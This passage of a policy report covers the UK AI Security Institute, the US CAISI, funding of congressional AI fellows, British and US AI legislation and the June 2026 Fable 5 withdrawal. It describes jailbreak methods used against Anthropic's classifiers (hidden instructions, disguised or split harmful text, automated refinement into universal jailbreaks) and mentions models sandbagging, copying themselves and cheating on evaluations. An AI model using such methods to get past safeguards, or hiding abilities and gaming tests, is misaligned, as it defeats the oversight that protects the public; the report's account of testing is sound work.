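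Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Moskovitz therefore no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, although the charity still might.

Horizon now has more funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants from 11 sources between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through two charities that manage giving accounts for other donors. The filings do not show whose money that was, and it is still not public, although David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of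 the House's ethics office, asked in 2023 for full disclosure of who funded the fellows.

Many of the critics in 2023 were academics who wanted stricter rules on present harms, but in November 2025 a conservative outlet took up the story. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored a bill on AI chip exports. His office did not answer questions about the fellow's role. Horizon has also built links on the right. It arranged with the Foundation for American Innovation to run a workshop on AI policy careers in August 2026, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

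Both sides agree that Congress has too few technical staff of its own. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm. But in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he asked why Congress relies on outsiders "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress has already done some of this through the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for it and has expanded its science and technology team from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kosar considers that better than nothing but no replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment. He thinks legislators hesitate to spend more because voters believe Congress already has too many staff.

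### Training officials instead

Imperial College London instead teaches people who already work in government. Its AI Policy Fellowship took 20 senior British civil servants in 2025. They kept their jobs, met in person four times over nine months and each worked on a project with an academic mentor, according to Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice*. Most of the projects described there concern the government's own use of AI or the national economy, such as adapting language models to summarize research evidence. One was about whether AI that can explain its decisions would suit safety-critical uses. At the last session, evaluation specialists advised the fellows to record how long a task takes, and how often staff make mistakes, before bringing in an AI tool.

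The 2026 group includes officials who are directly responsible for rules. Gabi Commatteo, a lawyer who previously worked at AISI, leads the team at Britain's medicines regulator that is writing a national framework for AI in medical devices. Andy Corcoran runs AISI's partnerships with national security bodies. Imperial College London lists 23 fellows in all, most of them from departments that use AI more than they regulate it.

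The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* is a much shorter American counterpart. It invited congressional staff to Georgetown University for seven Friday evening sessions of two and a half hours each, 17.5 hours in total, from March 20 to May 1, 2026.

This design avoids much of the dispute over outside pay because the government still employs the fellow. It also keeps the knowledge in government after the course ends, whereas a TechCongress or Horizon fellow may leave after a year. But a few sessions will not teach a lawyer to break a model's safeguards, so an official in Commatteo's position still needs someone else to do that.

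## The UK AI Security Institute

British officials can ask the AI Security Institute (AISI) to try to break a model's safeguards, and its jailbreak tests provide much of the public evidence on how well safeguards work. AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot order the developer to change anything, but companies have repaired many of the weaknesses it found. By the end of November 2026, Parliament had passed no law setting safety duties for developers of frontier models.

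### From taskforce to security institute

AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired it and recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept it. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited Sunak with founding "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

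Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, presenting the name as a better description of what the staff already did. In the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that AISI would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He said the institute's work did not center on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department addressed elsewhere.

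In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said AISI has "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". It also has policy and operations staff. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement gives no separate figure for AISI.

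AISI's place in government is also unclear from the outside. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in 2026. At the end of November AISI's website still named that department as its parent, on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In October the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, led the publication of new AI security measures, with AISI among the co-publishers. The Cabinet Office also published Narayan's speech jointly with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan attends cabinet, so AISI's work now has a route to senior ministers whichever department pays its staff.

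### How AISI tests a model

Before testing a model, AISI negotiates access with the developer. Anthropic has a testing agreement with AISI. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent, with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each with a commitment to work with AISI. A research partnership with Google DeepMind, begun in November 2025, provides for shared data and joint publications. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, attributes developers' continued cooperation to the quality of the tests.

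Testers' access varies by developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The company gave testers prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, along with versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. They could also grade the protected model's answers more easily by comparing them with fully harmful answers from the unprotected one.

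Anthropic also gave AISI descriptions of how the safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities and the detailed list of what the model must refuse. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so even when an attempt failed they could tell whether they were getting closer. As in the later GPT-5.6 tests, such access helps AISI find flaws sooner, but the time AISI takes to find them is then a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need.

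Testing then proceeds in rounds. At critical times, Anthropic's engineers and the government testers were in touch daily. AISI's staff run many of their evaluations on Inspect, free software that AISI wrote. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use it. In 2025, AISI's researchers tested for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also looked for early signs that a model could copy itself and for "sandbagging", where a model hides its abilities during a test.

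AISI tells developers directly about weaknesses in their safeguards so that they can start fixing them. It also briefs other government departments and runs exercises with national security agencies, and Kyle promised that allies would receive its research. The public learns much less, and some of what outsiders know about particular models comes from the companies' own system cards.

### A year of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

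Anthropic's account, published on September 12, 2025, describes a set of test findings and the repairs that followed. Over the previous year, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The testers got past early versions with hidden instructions. They also disguised harmful requests, or split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, so that the classifiers failed to recognize it. Several of these attacks were universal jailbreaks. Finally, they built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

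Anthropic patched the hidden-instruction weaknesses and trained its detection systems to recognize more kinds of disguise. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks, because it judged that blocking only that one would leave the underlying weakness in place. It was still using the automated system's jailbreak to improve its defenses when it published the account.

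This whole account comes from Anthropic, which gains from showing that it invites scrutiny and acts on it. The company did not say which findings were AISI's and which were CAISI's, when each was made, or how often each attack worked before and after the fix. AISI supports part of the account. Beaumont wrote that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that AISI's work with developers had produced concrete fixes. He did not describe the fixes or say whether they had withstood a second attack.

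This case offers better evidence than most accounts of technical advice that testers caused a change, because Anthropic credited government staff with prompting the redesign when it could have presented it as its own idea. Other developers also benefited a little, since Anthropic described the types of attack in enough detail for them to check their own filters. But Anthropic decided which flaws mattered, how to fix them and what to publish, and no rule was then introduced requiring it to keep the repairs in its next model.

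### A promised law that did not arrive

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Soon after the party won, it made a weaker commitment in the King's Speech, where a British government announces its planned laws, saying only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The speech of May 13, 2026 included bills on cybersecurity, health data and digital identity but no AI bill, as Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

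By October 2026 ministers had evidence of jailbreaks, since AISI had published its two-year record of them five months earlier. But the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Members of the House of Lords had meanwhile asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, a proposal covered in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

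The government responded on October 12 with a package of security measures, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most concrete measure extended the use of frontier AI to defend government systems, after two pilots had helped staff find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. The rest were mostly plans for officials to examine how organizations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, prepare with AISI for emergencies involving autonomous AI agents, and support methods of verifying developers' claims about their models.

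Narayan told AI companies the same day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." No British law on frontier models backed that request. He had opened the speech with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws on child labor had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI resembles the inspectorate more in its expertise than in its powers, since the first factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission.

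### The AI clause in the cyber bill

A week later the government added AI to a bill that was already going through Parliament. Ministers had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 12, 2025, according to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centers and companies that manage other organizations' IT. Firms would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face larger fines than now. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" to these services and impose security duties on them, according to a UK government case study.

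Accounts of the new clause, tabled on October 19, differ on how far it goes. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and then set the details through secondary legislation (rules they make under powers in an act).

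Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary in UnHerd, reads the clause much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could become a critical supplier wherever in the world it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and punish it for refusing. Smith also objects that ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament very little time to examine it.

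The two descriptions are compatible, because the clause leaves the detail to ministers, who could require incident reports first and add inspections later. On Smith's reading, it could give officials a legal way to test the safeguards of a model that hospitals or power companies depend on. But this would depend on who the developer's customers are. A developer that supplies no essential services could avoid testing, even if its model gave a private user detailed help with a weapon. Ministers have yet to write the rules that will determine whether the power covers jailbreaks.

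The bill was still not law on November 30, 2026. That day, the Prime Minister's Office said the government would pass it and table another amendment committing ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services. The announcement followed a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, and Burnham said AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

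### "Guardrails for growth"

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed official criticism of the British approach, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on November 18, 2026. The report praises AISI as an internationally recognized center of expertise but lists ten gaps in the framework around it. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, are Labour, so the governing party's own MPs were telling ministers that the voluntary system was not enough.

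Access is one of the main concerns. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety.

A second gap is that AISI can check a repair only if the developer provides a suitable version of the model. AISI did not have one for OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5. OpenAI probably did not act in bad faith, but it did not need AISI's approval to go ahead. The public has no independent measurement of Anthropic's 2025 repairs.

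The committee also wants the state to be able to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The other two powers, to demand access or a retest, are for collecting evidence, whereas stopping a release requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. The committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament should make such decisions, and the first gap it identifies is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Without that definition, a minister with the power to stop releases would have little to rely on except personal judgment.

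Several other gaps arise at times that a pre-release test would miss. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before it plans to sell it. Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the committee asks for stronger safeguards before publication. It also calls for mandatory incident reports, better protection for whistleblowers and clearer routes to compensation. It doubts that any single law could do all this and suggests combining targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

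Burnham adopted some of these ideas on November 30, when he appeared before a committee of senior MPs. De Zoete and Burnikell had written to him the day before. He read out their warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this judgment highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported. Burnham had the letter published that afternoon and proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The people doing the checks might be "embedded within the AI labs".

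AISI's advice went from its directors to the prime minister to the public in about a day, a speed few technical advisers anywhere could match. Companies again received a request, with Burnham asking them to be transparent and offering AISI's help with independent evaluation. Byrne asked whether they would accept his principles, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the leading labs had told him intervention was needed.

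### Would legal powers cost Britain its access?

Ministers defend international action by arguing that Britain cannot manage these risks alone. Narayan said that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island", and the government plans to seek an agreement on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. Smith argued more bluntly that British demands could drive foreign developers away. Britain has no general-purpose model developer that competes with the leaders, so its companies and cyber defenders depend on American and Chinese models.

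Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These numbers support a modest version of the argument. Britain had no law on frontier models, so its 7% must have another cause, perhaps other regulation or companies' commercial plans. The EU has an AI law and many other digital rules, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. But the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, and a developer might tolerate rules there that it would not accept in a smaller market.

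AISI's defenders also argue that companies cooperate with it because it is not a regulator. The Anthropic case makes this plausible, since a company would hesitate to give a list of its known vulnerabilities to an agency that could fine it. But nobody has compared the two arrangements, because Britain has never had a regulator with a legal right to test these models. Companies may also cooperate partly to avoid something stricter, as Araujo and colleagues suggested in their study of the first institutes. Labour was promising binding rules for much of the time AISI was building its access. If that promise helped, access could become harder to keep once developers conclude that no law is coming.

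In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

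The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. Though short for a research program, 17 days is a long interruption to pre-release testing, because AISI may need only hours or days to find a serious flaw and the company needs time to fix it before launch.

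AISI's lack of regulatory powers did not protect it here, because the objection came from a foreign government and did not concern how AISI treats companies. A British law might not have worked much better, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between defying the White House, breaking British law and keeping their new models out of Britain. Keeping the models out would probably have been easiest. Britain's leverage is over what companies sell to British customers, and using it means accepting that some models will arrive late.

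Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help set standards for private British testing firms and to do more research on verification, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Burnham has since given AISI more work. It is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and he has offered its expertise to both the companies and other countries.

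Parliament could also give legal powers to a different body and leave AISI as the tester. The cyber bill already takes a similar approach by giving powers to ministers and existing regulators. Companies might still tell AISI less if they expected its findings to reach an enforcer, so a law would need to limit how officials could use information that developers volunteer. The law could compel developers only where cooperation has failed, such as when a developer refuses access before a British release or will not let AISI retest a serious flaw. Developers that already work with AISI as closely as Anthropic did in 2025 would seldom deal with the enforcer.

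## The US testing center: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

Most of the leading developers whose models AISI tests are American, and the US government has its own testers at CAISI. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model, repair a safeguard or delay a release. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors in four months, and White House officials took more control over what it published and whom its senior staff reported to.

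### A new mission in 2025

The Biden administration set up the center as the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff drafted guidelines on preventing misuse of AI models and worked with their British counterparts to test models before release. In November 2024 the institute founded an international network of government testing bodies, whose ten members include Japan, Kenya and the EU, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

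In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center continued testing models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to compare American and foreign models, look for backdoors in the foreign ones and help industry write voluntary standards.

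CAISI became industry's main contact in the government and took on the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Its staff therefore judge the models of companies whose interests they also defend abroad. The name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump began calling AI "super intelligence". The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

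### A small budget and five agreements

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because a federal technology fund also lent it $10 million over two years. By Transformer's count, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply that AISI spends $80 million to $90 million a year. CAISI's team is still widely respected and includes Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions.

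On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements from its website without explanation.

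Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released to the public.

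Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them, but not how hard they are to get past. That may partly explain why the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, as Transformer pointed out. CAISI may also have found weaknesses that the companies did not publish. A year earlier, Anthropic had credited both institutes with finding the jailbreaks that led it to redesign its classifiers.

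Ball and Frazier argue in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the president probably could not make this testing compulsory without a new law. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defense, to require tests of AI models, but Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier think the act lets officials gather information about industrial capacity but does not clearly let them demand a model for vetting.

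One proposal is a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber risk, it would warn the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could use the time to help hospitals, local governments and businesses prepare. Developers would have reason to agree, since a company that skipped the tests would get the blame for any attack that followed. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

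### Testing Chinese models

CAISI's best-known evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

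The evaluation showed that DeepSeek had neglected basic protection. It was weaker evidence of how the American models would fare against attackers as skilled as AISI's testers. CAISI also had no agreement with DeepSeek that might have led the company to repair its models. The finding was most useful to businesses choosing a model, and Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates".

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its testing methods in more detail. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, published GLM-5.2's weights in June 2026, so CAISI could download the model and run it on its own servers. The testers posed 30 cybersecurity requests, each with a plainly stated malicious purpose. They then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on that model. Other AI models graded the answers for compliance, and the testers separately measured how much relevant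 detail each answer contained, because a model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The tasks had no openly malicious wording, and GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. If a rule required testing only with requests that stated a criminal purpose, GLM-5.2 would have scored well, and the tests would not have shown that it agrees to build attacks when no such purpose is stated.

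CAISI acknowledges that these results have limits. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, testing with prompts gives only a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it. The comparison with American models is also uneven, because CAISI tested those with the classifiers that the public versions use but tested GLM-5.2 without any, as a person running it at home would use it. The gap therefore reflects differences in how the models are distributed as well as the quality of Z.ai's training.

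### Guidance from the tests

CAISI also learned from its own tests that models can cheat, for example by finding an answer they were meant to work out. In December 2025 it published advice based on its experience of using AI tools to search its evaluation records for cheating, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. A regulator would need such methods if a law required developers to pass a specified test, since a model that cheated could get a meaningless score.

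CAISI then drafted broader voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the draft by March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with evidence from the university's recent research on the reliability of AI agents.

### Two directors and an executive order

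In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. Chris Fall took over the same month.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) called it the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far. The order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

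The order gave the central testing job to other agencies. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) are to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and decide which models are powerful enough for the order to cover. The head of the NSA decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Secrecy could block even the private repairs that voluntary testing usually produces, because a developer could hardly fix a weakness it had not been told about.

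A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which rests on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results inside the government, but some officials thought the order had given the center's existing work to a new group.

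Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, also took charge of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

ABC News's November 8 report that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8, and NIST released it on July 17, more than five weeks after reports of the pause. A joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed on July 23. NIST also lists a later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and new guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. A draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out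 dangerous tasks is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

| Subject | Published before the June instruction | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' abilities | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Propaganda in Chinese models | Included in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation | Absent from the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments |
| Individual American models | Joint tests with AISI, before the 2025 change of name | None listed |
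| Guidance | Benchmarks, cheating and statistics | Incident response and help with dangerous tasks |

CAISI has published no assessment devoted to an American model since June, though its reports still include American models as comparisons. It had published little about them before June either. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations but released only a handful, and the recent ones concerned Chinese models. The instruction therefore made little difference to what CAISI published about the models Americans use most. The administration may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the pause, but the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press.

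NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the best American models did considerably better. Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27, four days after the assessment. Publishing the assessment gave companies those days to strengthen their defenses, but neither CAISI nor AISI had the power to delay the release.

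### Security, coordination and the critics

The administration has not publicly explained the June instruction in detail. According to the Journal, it came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI policy as "a whole-of-government effort". There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a report ranking models by their ability to attack computers could also help criminals choose one. But CAISI described its methods and results in its GLM-5.2 report without including any working jailbreaks.

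On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He supported the effort to protect infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his view, published findings help outside researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together.

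In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, released by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek had included such findings, among them that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that allows officials to withhold them.

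Khanna also asked why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although the Commerce Department said Fall had resigned. He thought it was dangerous to leave CAISI without a permanent director while Chinese models were catching up. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

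### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run CAISI. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

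Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because good tests are of little use if the president does not hear about them. Transformer found that CAISI had only a minor part in the June decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, even though its staff seem to have tested one of them days before.

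Burnham's publication of the AISI directors' letter suggests that a testing body can be close to a leader and still speak publicly. CAISI is in a more difficult position because Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told it to stop publishing, would also supervise its senior staff. A permanent director and a legal duty to publish findings, except for dangerous details, would let CAISI advise the White House and still inform the public without White House permission.

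### Bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing role into law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The law would make CAISI harder for a future administration to abolish, but developers could still refuse its tests.

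The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million for CAISI and have it license private organizations to audit frontier developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI's technical staff would spend part of their time evaluating auditors rather than testing models themselves.

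By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. CAISI already does testing but lacks the power to block models. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

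Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator's technical staff would test models and supply evidence for a decision to block one. Without a fixed federal standard, much would depend on their judgment of how dangerous the model was, and a developer could dispute that judgment more easily than a failed test with a published pass mark.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require every advanced model to be evaluated and approved before its developer released it. This would remove the weakness that AISI and CAISI share, since a company that refused to cooperate could not launch its model. The regulator would also need many more testers than CAISI has, because a staff of that size would have to delay releases or approve models after very little testing.

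The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a model during development and internal use, and check whether engineers had repaired a reported flaw. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the regulator would need much of that time to recruit evaluators whom the companies also want to hire.

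## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report, June 2026

Congress has never passed a law for blocking dangerous AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market. The order came three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and one day after the head of Amazon told the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had jailbroken it. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later. The government has not published the order or its evidence. Most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic's own tests and what officials told reporters.

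### Before the release

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted organizations use the model to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

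Anthropic told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June executive order on voluntary model testing.

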